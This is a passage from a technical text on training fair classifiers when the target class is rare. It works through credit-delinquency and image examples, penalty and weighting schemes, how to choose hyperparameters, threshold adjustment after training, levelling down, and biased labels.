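Song and colleagues chose the second remedy for Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 anonymised consumer records. The features include income, debt, open accounts and past late payments. The task is to predict who will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as 6.7% of the borrowers did. The positive label is delinquency, so a positive decision is a warning rather than an approval.

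The groups are borrowers under 25 and everyone else. Under-25s make up 1.4% of the data, or about 2,070 people, of whom about 217 became delinquent. The models are group-blind, since age enters only through the fairness penalty. The researchers split the data into five parts with the same mix of cells and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four.

An ordinary support vector machine flagged none of the delinquent borrowers. The researchers then weighted a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, which lowers the best threshold for flagging a borrower from a 50% chance of delinquency to 20%. The new model still missed 63.6% of delinquent borrowers, and its reported cost-sensitive risk implies that it also wrongly flagged about 3% of all borrowers. Its accuracy was therefore about 92.7%, below the 93.3% of a classifier that flags nobody, so a lender who judged the models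 by accuracy would have chosen the one that caught no delinquent borrowers.

Cost weighting also exposed an equal opportunity gap of 12.7 points. The first model had no gap because it found no positive cases in either group. Song and colleagues then added a linear penalty. At λ = 0.9 the gap was 0.15 points, and the cost-sensitive risk was almost unchanged, at 0.0399 compared with 0.0401 without the penalty. Flagging nobody would give a risk of 0.0535. Both the risk and the gap rose once λ passed about 1.1, and at λ = 2 the gap was 48.9 points. A linear penalty can outweigh the hinge loss, just as it can the logistic loss. Logistic regression showed the same pattern, but its gap closed at a λ of about 0.4.

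The figure of 0.15 points is imprecise. A true positive rate measured on 217 people has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the researchers picked λ = 0.9 using the same predictions. The penalty clearly removed much of the gap, but the gap among future borrowers could still be several points.

The unchanged risk is also weaker evidence than it seems. Closing a 12.7-point gap among 217 people means finding about 28 more of them. Even without any extra false alarms, this would lower the risk by only 0.00015. Equal opportunity could raise the risk by much more if the disadvantaged group made up a third of the borrowers.

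The penalty closes the gap by raising the scores of under-25s, so the weighted model must have missed more of their delinquencies. Raising these scores flags more young people, possibly including some who would have paid on time. A lender who wants to protect reliable young borrowers should limit the difference in false positive rates instead.

### How rarity changes the effect of λ

A λ tuned on a common class can be far too strong for a rare one. The equal opportunity objective averages the loss over all n people but the fairness term over only the n⁺ positives, so each positive has n/n⁺ times as much weight in the fairness term as in the loss. If 500 of 1,000 borrowers are delinquent, that factor is 2, and if only 67 are, it is about 15.

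Song and colleagues' formula for the best classifier shows what this does to the thresholds. Let π be the share of positives and β group a's share of those positives, and let g be 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b. A group-aware lender flags a borrower whose chance of delinquency p satisfies

p > α / (1 − (λ/π)(g − β)).

If the denominator is zero or negative, the lender flags nobody in that group. The table uses λ = 0.1, equal costs for the two kinds of mistake, and positives split evenly between the groups.

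| Share of positives | λ/π | Threshold, a | Threshold, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 56% | 45% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 100% | 33% |
| 6.7% | 1.5 | Nobody flagged | 29% |

To get the thresholds in the first row when 6.7% of people are positive, the developer would need a λ of 0.013. The same problem arises when a developer tunes λ and then oversamples the positives from 6.7% to 50% of the training data. This increase in π weakens the penalty by a factor of about 7.5, although λ has not changed.

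A group-blind model can work with a larger λ because the probability of belonging to group a replaces g in the formula, and this probability is often close to β. That is how λ = 0.9 could work in the credit study. For a group-aware lender with the same data and costs, the formula would set the threshold at 28% for older borrowers and 1.4% for under-25s, so the lender would flag almost every young borrower.

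Demographic parity involves no division by π, but rarity still restricts λ. The consistency theorem discussed earlier sets a maximum λ for the logistic loss with a linear penalty, and this maximum shrinks as the lowest chance in group a approaches zero.

When a class is rare, many people have a 1% or lower chance of belonging to it. If the lowest chance in group a is 1%, a group-aware model with two equally large groups needs a λ below 0.02, which keeps group a's threshold below 51%. If the lowest chance is 0.1%, λ must be below 0.002.

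### Batches with an empty cell

Rarity also makes the disparity hard to estimate when a network trains on small batches. Suppose positives in the smaller group make up 1% of the data. The probability that a random batch of 128 contains none of them is 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%. Another 36% of batches contain exactly one, so the group's measured true positive rate is either 0% or 100%. In the credit data, delinquent under-25s make up 0.14% of the records. About 83% of batches of 128 would contain none, as would 5% of batches of 2,048.

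If a training program skips the fairness term whenever a cell is empty, the term applies to only 72% of batches in the first case and 17% in the credit data, which weakens it as a smaller λ would. Treating the missing rate as zero is worse because it creates a false gap.

One remedy is to use stratified batches, which contain a fixed number of examples from each cell, such as 32 from each of four. The developer must then weight each example in the loss by its cell's share of the data divided by its cell's share of the batch. A cell that makes up 1% of the data but 25% of the batch gets a weight of 1/25. Without this correction, the model learns from the wrong class shares. Stratified batches also repeat the rare examples often, which encourages overfitting. If the cell has 100 of 10,000 records, one pass of 78 batches uses each of the 100 about 25 times.

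Another remedy is to remember earlier batches. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, keep a running average for each cell because small batches and class imbalance make batch estimates unstable. They average the features of each cell's members, which their method uses as reference points when it compares a model's explanations across groups. The same formula can track a true positive rate:

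new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × batch value.

With γ = 0.05, the running average is about as precise as an average over 39 batches, but it lags behind the model because values from more than 20 batches ago still have a combined weight of 36%.

For a squared penalty, the developer can use the running average for the size and sign of the gap, and the current batch for the slope. This avoids most of the bias from squaring a noisy gap. Popoola and Sheppard also hold their averages fixed when they compute slopes, so that training can't reduce the penalty by moving the reference points.

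### What different weights do to the thresholds

The simplest correction for a rare class is to multiply the loss of every positive by a weight w. By the cost-sensitive rule, this lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/(1 + w) for everyone. A common choice for w is the ratio of negatives to positives. In the credit data this ratio is about 14, which puts the threshold at 6.7%, the share of positives.

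Training with this weight is meant to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. A classifier that flags nobody has a balanced error of 50%, compared with about 33% for the cost-weighted model in the credit study. But a weight of 14 implies that a miss is 14 times as bad as a false positive, while Song and colleagues assumed a ratio of four. A lender who knows the real costs should base the weight on those instead of the class shares.

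Class weights are the same for both groups. If the developer instead weights each of the four combinations of group and class by the inverse of its size, each group gets its own threshold, equal to the share of positives in that group.

Ferrari and Bacciu (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias and Class Imbalance in Machine Learning*, propose a different set of weights. They argue that class imbalance and unfairness both arise because errors on common examples outweigh errors on rare ones. Suppose 80% of group a and 20% of an equally large group b are positive. Negatives in group a and positives in group b make up only 20% of the data, so they get a weight of 80/20 = 4. This raises the threshold to 80% in group a and lowers it to 20% in group b.

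Their FBI-loss makes such a weight depend on the model's current error. It multiplies the logistic loss of an under-represented example by

K^(ξ·|y − p|),

where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, p is the predicted probability, K is the ratio of common to rare examples, and ξ is a setting for the strength of the correction. With K = 14 and ξ = 1, a positive with a predicted probability of 10% has a weight of 11. The weight falls to 3.7 at a probability of 50% and to 1.3 at 90%. The resulting threshold is about 12%, the same as for a constant weight of 7.

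The table shows the thresholds that these schemes would produce on the credit data if a group-aware model minimised the weighted loss perfectly.

| Scheme | Older borrowers | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 50% | 50% |
| Misses cost four times as much | 20% | 20% |
| FBI-loss for the rare class, ξ = 1 | 12% | 12% |
| Balanced class weights | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Balanced cell weights | 6.6% | 10.5% |
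| Mismatch weights | 7.8% | 92% |

With the mismatch weights, the lender would find almost no delinquent under-25s. Because delinquency is more common among under-25s than among older borrowers, the scheme treats young delinquents as a matched combination and gives them no extra weight, even though they are the smallest cell. Ferrari and Bacciu derived these weights for data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, so a developer should not apply them unchanged to a rare class.

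Balanced cell weights also shift the thresholds in the wrong direction here, giving under-25s a higher threshold than older borrowers even though the model already misses more of the under-25s' delinquencies. Cell sizes alone do not show which group a classifier serves badly. Repeated weighted training avoids this by setting its weights from the classifier's measured rates.

Ferrari and Bacciu tested FBI-loss on synthetic data with 100,000 training examples, varying both the imbalance and the difficulty of the task. Under severe imbalance, ordinary training did worse than random guessing on the under-represented examples. FBI-loss gave more even results than two other cost-based losses and two fairness methods. Easy tasks needed almost no correction and harder tasks needed more, so imbalance is most harmful where the classes overlap.

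On the Adult data, the differences in error rates between genders were about as large with FBI-loss as with the fairness methods. FBI-loss also took less time to tune and train than the Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues. However, Ferrari and Bacciu chose every method's settings by its performance on both the common and the rare combinations. This criterion fits the aim of FBI-loss better than it fits the aim of methods designed for equalized odds.

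### Why weights fade in networks that fit their data

Class weights matter much less when a network fits its training data perfectly. Every example's loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 14 changes little. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives this as their main weakness, citing earlier work by Byrd and Lipton.

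A case with one feature x shows how the effect disappears. Suppose the nearest negative is at x = 0 and the nearest positive at x = 1. The score is s(x − b), where b is the position of the boundary and s its steepness. For confident correct decisions, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin. With a weight w on positives, the best boundary is then

b = 1/2 − ln(w)/(2s).

For w = 14, the boundary is at 0.37 when s = 10, 0.47 when s = 50 and 0.49 when s = 100. Training keeps increasing s because steeper scores reduce the loss, so the boundary moves back toward the middle.

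Dividing the margin by a different constant for each class has a lasting effect. If the loss uses m/ρ₊ for positives and m/ρ₋ for negatives, the boundary settles at

b = ρ₋/(ρ₊ + ρ₋),

however steep the scores become. With ρ₊ = 2 and ρ₋ = 1, it stays at 1/3, twice as far from the nearest positive as from the nearest negative.

Cortes and colleagues combine such constants with class weights in a family of losses called GCA. During training, losses in a second family, GLA, add a constant to each class's score based on how common the class is. Both families are designed to lower balanced error and don't take groups into account. The researchers prove bounds on how far the balanced error can be from its minimum after imperfect training. If p is the share of the rarest class, the bound grows like 1/√p for GCA and at least like 1/p for GLA. When p is 0.1%, these factors are about 32 and 1,000.

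They tested the losses on photographs with a 32-layer network. The table gives the average error over the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset when the common classes have 100 or 1,000 times as many images as the rare ones. LDAM is an older loss that requires a wider margin for rare classes, and logit adjustment is the simplest member of the GLA family.

| Loss | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
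| Ordinary cross-entropy | 36.6% | 63.3% |
| Class weights | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| LDAM | 34.1% | 63.4% |
| Logit adjustment | 27.0% | 55.4% |
| GCA | 25.7% | 53.5% |
| GLA | 24.8% | 53.9% |

Cross-entropy is the logistic loss extended to many classes. Class weights gave a higher error than no weights in 11 of 12 settings, which covered three datasets and four kinds of imbalance.

Adding a constant to a score has the same effect as weighting the loss once the loss is close to e^(−m), so the effect of logit adjustment would also fade if the scores grew without limit. It worked here, probably because training stopped after 200 passes and regularisation limited the scores.

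The default constants in GCA are the cube roots of the class sizes, so the common class gets the larger constant. In the example with one feature, this would move the boundary towards the rare class. A developer should therefore check on validation data whether the default helps.

### Wider margins for small cells

*FIFA* (2022) extends the idea of class margins to cells. The argument starts from a bound on the error for new examples, in which each class contributes a term of order 1/(γ√n). Here n is the number of training examples in the class and γ its margin, the smallest by which the model classifies any of them correctly. Moving the boundary widens one class's margin and narrows the other's by the same amount. The sum of the two terms is smallest when

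γ₊/γ₋ = (n₋/n₊)^(1/4).

When negatives outnumber positives 14 to 1, the positives should have a margin 1.9 times as wide as the negatives' margin. LDAM follows this rule. *FIFA* adds a fairness term for each cell to the bound, so a class with a very small cell counts as if it had fewer examples. It then gives the smaller group in each class an additional margin, which the developer tunes.

During training, the loss subtracts the required margin from the score of the correct class. For a positive with a score of 2, a required margin of 1 raises the logistic loss from 0.13 to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the score up. Where the classes overlap, the margin also changes the threshold, which is the probability of being positive above which the classifier predicts positive. A required margin of 2 for positives and none for negatives lowers the threshold from 50% to 36%. The trained classifier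 does not need group membership to make predictions.

The researchers combined these margins with Agarwal and colleagues' grid search and trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with gender as the group. The table shows the violation of equalized odds on test data, in percentage points.

| Tolerance | Ordinary cross-entropy | LDAM | FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
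| 5 | 17.9 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 26.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

At the strictest tolerance, the network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had a fairness violation of only 6.7 points on its training data, so most of its disparity appeared only on new images. LDAM removed most of this additional disparity without using groups, and the extra margins in FIFA reduced it further.

The improvement probably came with more mistakes. The researchers compared models by a score that combines balanced error and disparity. At the strictest tolerance, the score was 14.0% for ordinary cross-entropy and 6.7% for FIFA. If the score weights the two parts equally, the balanced error was about 7.7% for cross-entropy and 10.7% for FIFA.

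The researchers also appear to have picked the best models by their test results, which favours FIFA because it has more settings to try. With logistic regression at the same tolerance, FIFA reduced the test violation from 6.7 to 2.8 points on Adult but made almost no difference on the Dutch census, where the violation was 4.4 points in both cases.

FIFA subtracts its margins from the scores, so their effect could fade, as it can with logit adjustment. The FIFA paper cites a study arguing that the scores must be multiplied instead, but responds that that study considered a different situation. The paper's results show that subtraction can work in a network trained for a limited time.

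### How class and group shares change the measured disparity

True and false positive rates compare people with the same label, so for a fixed classifier they do not depend on how common that label is. The demographic parity gap does. The share of a group that the lender flags is

π_g × true positive rate + (1 − π_g) × false positive rate,

where π_g is the share of positives in the group. Suppose the true positive rate is 40% in group a and 27% in group b, and the false positive rate is 3% in both.

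| Positives in each group | Flagged, a | Flagged, b | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.5% | 15.0% | 6.5 points | 0.70 |
| 6.7% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 0.9 points | 0.84 |

In the second row, a demographic parity limit of 1 point would allow a 13-point gap in true positive rates. The ratio of the flagging rates would also exceed four fifths. A developer who oversamples positives should therefore measure demographic parity on data with the original class shares.

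Group shares affect measures that average over the whole population, such as the covariance between group and score. A covariance limit of 0.032 allowed a difference of 0.1 between the groups' average scores in the lending example, but it would allow a difference of 1.2 in the credit data.

The measure that FERMI penalises also shrinks when one group is small. For the 12.7-point gap among delinquent borrowers, the measure is about 12 times smaller than it would be if half of them were under 25. With the same λ, the penalty would therefore do much less for a small group. Stating the limit as a difference between rates avoids this.

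### Correcting imbalance before disparity

A developer should correct for the rare class before adding a fairness term, as Song and colleagues did. A model that flags nobody has no gap to reduce. Changing the class weights also moves the thresholds, which changes both the gap and the λ needed to close it. A developer who tunes λ first has to retune it after every change to the weights.

With the costs settled, the developer can increase λ from zero while tracking both the gap and each group's miss rate. The miss rates matter because the gap can also shrink when the model finds fewer positives in the better-served group or stops flagging anyone. If the miss rates rise too far, the developer can add a minimum true positive rate for each group or choose a less strict tolerance. Raising the cost of a miss to compensate would change the lender's stated costs, and the developer would then have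 to tune λ again.

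## Choosing the settings and judging the trained model

All of these methods require the developer to choose a setting, such as the penalty weight λ or the tolerance ε. A poor choice can close the gap between groups by making the model useless, and the developer cannot detect this from the gap alone.

### Steps from the split to the report

1. Split the records into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of cells in each. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used 60% of the records for training and 20% for each of the other two.
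2. Write down the rule for choosing a setting before training anything.
3. Train at a range of values of λ or ε, including no fairness term at all, and repeat each one with several random seeds.
4. Plot the average validation error of each setting against its average gap. Settings that no other setting beats on both form the estimated trade-off curve.
5. Apply the rule from step 2.
6. Measure the chosen model once on the test set. For every group, report the number of people, the approval rate and the true and false positive rates, along with the gap.

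The lending data are barely large enough for a separate validation set. A 20% validation set would contain 12 of the 60 repayers in group b, so each one would change that group's true positive rate by about 8 points. Cross-validation is better here because it uses every record for validation once.

The setting with the smallest validation gap can be a very poor choice. Suppose the validation data contain 400 repayers and 400 defaulters from group a, and 100 of each from group b.

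| λ | Repayers approved, a | Repayers approved, b | Gap | Defaulters approved, a | Defaulters approved, b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 70% | 15 points | 20% | 10% | 18.0% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 79% | 5 points | 20% | 18% | 18.3% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 80% | 2 points | 19% | 20% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 60% | 1 point | 10% | 9% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 4% | 4% | 37.0% |

The smallest gap is at λ = 1, where a repayer in group b has a 30% chance of a loan, compared with 70% without the penalty. The lender would accept this drop in exchange for a difference that may not exist, since a gap measured on this sample has a margin of error of about 9 points.

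Donini and colleagues first discarded settings with less than 90% of the best accuracy. Their rule would exclude λ = 1 but select λ = 0.5, and that model still refuses ten more of group b's 100 repayers than the ordinarily trained model does. A safer rule is to consider only settings where the gap is at most 5 points and no group's true positive rate falls by more than, say, 2 points, and then take the one with the lowest error. This rule selects λ = 0.1.

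Picking the best of several random seeds can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a setting's validation gap averages 5 points and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, mostly by chance. The best of ten runs will typically show a gap below 1 point, but its gap among future applicants will still be close to 5. The developer should compare settings by their averages over seeds, then pick the final run without looking at its gap.

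### How much results vary between runs

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) measured this variation in the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), which compared training-time methods over 45,079 runs on 14 datasets. The table shows their results for training without a fairness term, with standard deviations over ten runs that used different seeds and data splits.

| Dataset and group | Records | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
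|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 1,000 | 75.2 ± 2.2% | 8.3 ± 6.1 points |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 67.1 ± 1.1% | 20.1 ± 4.0 points |
| Adult, gender | 45,222 | 85.4 ± 0.3% | 7.9 ± 2.9 points |
| Census income, race | 195,665 | 82.4 ± 0.1% | 6.2 ± 0.5 points |

On Adult, the gap varies about nine times as much as accuracy. If a new method leaves a gap of 5 points there in a single run, the method may have had no effect, because ordinary training sometimes produces a gap that small. Han and colleagues advise against using German credit and several other popular datasets to compare fairness methods, because the disparity in them is too small or too unstable.

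The gap also fluctuates more than accuracy within a single training run, for both tabular and image data, so a developer who stops training when the gap is lowest is again selecting on noise. Han and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate in stages and stopped once it fell below a fixed value, which gave stable results.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Accuracies reported for the Adult dataset in earlier papers differ by as much as 17 points, which Han and colleagues attribute to differences in data preparation and splits. When they prepared the data the same way for every method, they found that λ controlled the trade-off between accuracy and disparity for most methods.

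The best method overall in the benchmark was HSIC, a penalty that uses kernels to measure any statistical dependence between the predictions and the group. It did particularly well on tabular data and less well on images. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the group from the classifier's predictions, gave scattered results, and adjusting λ did not control them. The ranking is based mainly on demographic parity, and the benchmark covers only methods that act during training.

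### Adjusting thresholds after training

A lender could skip the fairness term, train the most accurate model it can, and then set a separate threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt tested whether any other method does better. They trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on six datasets. The main experiments used five US census tasks, such as predicting income or employment, with four racial groups and equalized odds as the criterion. For each task, they trained 20 combinations of a learner and a fairness method, each with 50 random settings.

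Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. The first was that threshold adjustment was held to exact equality while other methods only met looser limits. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any tolerance. The second was that the methods started from models of different quality, so a fairness method with a better learner may have performed better for that reason alone.

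"Unprocessing" is a way to compare models that have different fairness gaps. Suppose a fair model has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 2 points, while an ordinary model has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 15 points. Neither model is both more accurate and fairer than the other. The developer takes the fair model's scores and chooses the thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the accuracy rises only to 81%, still below the ordinary model's 82%, the ordinary model has the better scores. The developer then adjusts the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also 2 points and compares its accuracy with the fair model's original 80%.

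On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt chose the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of disparity. The adjusted model matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient method and FairGBM had the best trade-offs among the fairness methods, but exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

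Fairness methods still contributed on three of the five census tasks, where the most accurate scores came from a model that used one. Two of these models used a method that removed correlations with race from the data before training, and the third used Agarwal and colleagues' grid search.

The overall result has a theoretical explanation, because Hardt and colleagues had proved that adjusting thresholds is close to optimal for equalized odds if the scores are close to the true probabilities. Modern learners such as gradient boosting probably produce such scores on tables of census data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where this may not hold.

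Some later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared methods on synthetic records generated with noise to protect privacy. Methods that adjust the outputs gave the steadiest trade-offs, while exponentiated gradient kept more accuracy but reduced disparity less. Because of the noise, these results are indirect evidence about ordinary data.

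*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a result that instead favours training with a penalty over adjusting thresholds. On Adult, the model trained with its penalty had an accuracy of 83.3% and an error-rate gap of 2.3 points, compared with 80.3% and 2.1 points for the threshold-adjusted model. However, the adjusted model had a lower AUC, 84 against 90, so the two may have started from scores of different quality.

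Combining a fairness term in training with later adjustments to the outputs seems to add little. Zhang and colleagues, who derived the optimal fair classifier for several classes, trained with a fairness term until the disparity fell below a set level and then adjusted the outputs. The results usually fell between those of the two methods alone.

Threshold adjustment can also fail. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the Fairlearn library's version to 21 combinations of model and dataset. It narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points.

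Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap was defined as the largest difference between any two groups. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the method helped in 13 of the 14 cases.

The remaining failure came from choosing the thresholds on the training data, which a random forest fits almost perfectly. On a dataset of school students, the forest's gap rose from 24 points to 36. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the gap fell to 1 point.

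### When the group is unknown at prediction

To apply a separate threshold to each group, a lender must know every new applicant's group, but the law may bar it from using that information and applicants may withhold it. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, add that hospitals must remove identifying details before they share records, and that the users of a speech or face recognition system may be unknown.

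The case for a fairness term in the loss is strongest when a lender cannot use separate thresholds for each group, because the method that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison is then unavailable. However, a group-blind model can lose far more accuracy than a group-aware one.

Training can also improve the scores themselves. If a network has learned poor features for one group, moving that group's threshold only exchanges missed cases for false alarms. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, train a separate classifier for each patient group and another network that weights the classifiers based on the image. This network can also refer a case to a doctor, and it uses no demographic information about new patients.

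### Levelling down

A gap also closes if the better-served group does worse and nobody else benefits, which philosophers call levelling down. The outcome at λ = 1 in the invented table is even worse, because repayers in both groups lose.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in networks that classify face photographs. They trained models on CelebA with penalties of different strengths on the difference in true positive rates between men and women. As the difference shrank, accuracy fell both overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy. Other fairness methods they tested also lowered accuracy in every group.

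They explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels, errors that remain even on the training data, and extra errors on new images. When a large network fits its training images and each image has only one label, the first two parts nearly vanish, and the gap between groups depends on how well the network generalises for each one. A fairness penalty computed on the training data can still reduce the gap on new images by making the network less accurate for every group.

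The argument applies to models that fit their training data, so it is less relevant to linear models on tabular data. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group. That group's true positive rate is easier to manipulate, because a classifier that labels everyone positive has a rate of 100%. Their method generates additional images for whichever group does worst on held-out data. It was the only method they tested that raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group.

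Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to making one group worse off when this is not needed to help another. Missing more cancers among men, for example, does not help women with cancer. They believe that such levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, and that developers do not collect the evidence on harms needed to justify it. The objection is weaker when supply is limited. If a lender can make only 500 loans, refusing someone in group a frees a loan for someone in group b.

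Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as a true positive rate of at least 78% for every group. In the example with evenly spread chances, the best classifier under equal opportunity added 0.56 points of error and lowered group a's true positive rate from 78.1% to 71.3%. A lender could instead keep group a's threshold and lower group b's to 0.374, which makes both rates 78.1% and raises the error by 0.99 points. No one who would repay loses a loan, but the lender approves more people who default, so a minimum true positive rate also needs a limit on false positives or on total cost.

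In Cai and colleagues' definition of fairness without harm, each group has its own classifier. That classifier must make no more errors on the group than a single classifier trained on everyone would, and no more than any other group's classifier would. Error rates can still differ between groups. For example, the conditions hold for group a if its error is 15% with its own classifier, 17% with the shared one and 19% with group b's.

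The algorithm does not use recorded groups. One network sorts people into groups by their features while the other networks learn a classifier for each group, and training rewards classifiers that do well on their own group and worse on the others. In the experiments, the method outperformed alternatives that had access to the recorded groups. However, the learned groups need not match women and men or any other legally protected group, so the conditions can hold while one of those groups does worse than before. A developer who knows the recorded groups, even if only for the test data, should check those groups separately.

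### A penalty for the worst-off group in medical images

In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce disparities by age, race and sex together. They used 3,300 eye scans, about half of them from patients with glaucoma, and 82,282 chest X-rays that show at least one of three conditions.

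In every batch, the method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted risk. It adds a penalty unless these patients' lowest scores exceed the highest scores of healthy patients from all groups. A second penalty does the reverse for the group whose healthy patients have the highest predicted risk. Both penalties use a smooth version of the maximum, so several patients influence each step instead of one extreme case. The researchers chose λ on validation data (0.5 for the eye scans and 0.6 for the X-rays) and repeated the experiments with six seeds.

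The table shows the worst group's rate of correct results divided by the best group's, averaged over patients with and without the disease. A value of 1 means no disparity.

| Images and attribute | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Eye scans, age | 0.841 | 0.914 |
| Eye scans, race | 0.869 | 0.939 |
| Eye scans, sex | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Chest X-rays, age | 0.792 | 0.897 |
| Chest X-rays, race | 0.817 | 0.885 |
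| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.937 | 0.966 |

A measure of equalized odds, where 0 means no disparity, fell from 0.354 to 0.226 for the eye scans and from 0.254 to 0.127 for the X-rays, averaged over the three attributes. The AUC fell by only 0.006 for the eye scans and 0.007 for the X-rays. Adversarial training reached 0.154 on the X-rays, which is worse than 0.127, but the difference is smaller than the standard errors.

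These results suggest that a penalty need not seriously harm an image classifier's performance. Kurian and colleagues penalise poor separation between sick and healthy patients, so a network cannot lower the penalty by giving everyone the same score. But a ratio between the worst and the best group also improves if the best group does worse. The small loss of AUC makes a general decline unlikely, though only each group's separate rates could rule out this kind of levelling down.

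### When one group's labels are less reliable

All of these checks compare predictions with recorded labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. In segmentation, a network marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a skin lesion. The usual score is the area shared by the predicted and labelled outlines, divided by the total area they cover together.

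Researchers took 30,000 photographs of faces with accurate outlines and shrank the outlines for some of the women. When the share of altered outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 points to 17.0 when measured against the original outlines. The network had probably learned to draw women's outlines too small, which matched the faulty labels better. A developer with only the altered labels would have concluded that fairness was improving.

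Fairness penalties did not solve the problem. The table shows the average score and the gap, measured against the accurate outlines, when half of one group's labels were faulty. For the skin lesions, that group was patients with darker skin.

| Method | Faces: score | Faces: gap | Lesions: score | Lesions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 19.6 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 93.0 | 5.7 | 79.8 | 13.9 |
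| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0 | 5.6 | 79.6 | 13.6 |
| Separate labelling styles | 96.8 | 0.5 | 85.8 | 6.7 |

For the skin lesions, the penalties narrowed the gap but lowered the average score, so the score for patients with lighter skin must have fallen by at least as much as the average. Parikh and colleagues propose the last method, which learns how the labels differ between groups and then draws everyone's outlines in the style of the group with better labels. The developer has to know which group has the better labels to use this method.

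To look for such bias without accurate labels, the researchers trained a network on part of the data, used it to predict the rest, and counted the pixels where a confident prediction differed from the label. With half of the women's outlines altered, the rate of suspected errors was 15% for women and about 3% for men. The signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were faulty, because the network had learned the mistakes. A high rate can also reflect images that are harder to label. In the lesion images, the rate was twice as high for darker skin before the researchers altered anything.

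Carefully checking a small sample of labels gives more direct evidence. A lender, for example, could review 200 recorded defaults from each group to see how many were errors. Blum and Stangl show theoretically that a fairness constraint can correct some kinds of biased label, but the developer needs evidence of which kind is present.

### Warning signs

Narla's tests on Lending Club loans show why the gap or ratio should never be used alone to judge a model. Before adjustment, the model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% of the loans defaulted. Part of the rise came from a change in objective, because the software chose thresholds to optimise balanced accuracy.

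| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is almost zero and nearly everyone gets the same decision | A trivial classifier | Compare the error with that of refusing or approving everyone |
| The gap shrinks and the worst-off group also does worse | Levelling down | Compare each group's rates with those at λ = 0 on held-out data |
| The ratio between groups is close to 1, but all groups' rates have moved sharply | A shift in every threshold | Compare the share of positive decisions with the share of positive labels |
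| The gap is small in training and large in validation | Overfitting, or thresholds chosen on training data | Choose the thresholds, or retrain the last layer, on separate data |
| The gap changes greatly between seeds | Too few people in a cell, or an unstable method | Report the standard deviation over at least ten seeds and splits |
| The gap is close to 100 points | A group with a handful of people | Count each group and recalculate with groups of at least 30 |
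| Changing λ moves the penalty but not the true gap | A surrogate that a few extreme scores can satisfy | Plot the true gap against the surrogate and look at the largest scores |
| The gap closes and then opens in the other direction | Too large a λ | Track the signed gap over a finer range of λ |
| A new method easily beats threshold adjustment | A better starting model or a looser tolerance | Unprocess both models and compare them at the same gap |
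| Confident disagreements with the labels are concentrated in one group | Less reliable labels, or harder cases | Have experts relabel a random sample from each group |
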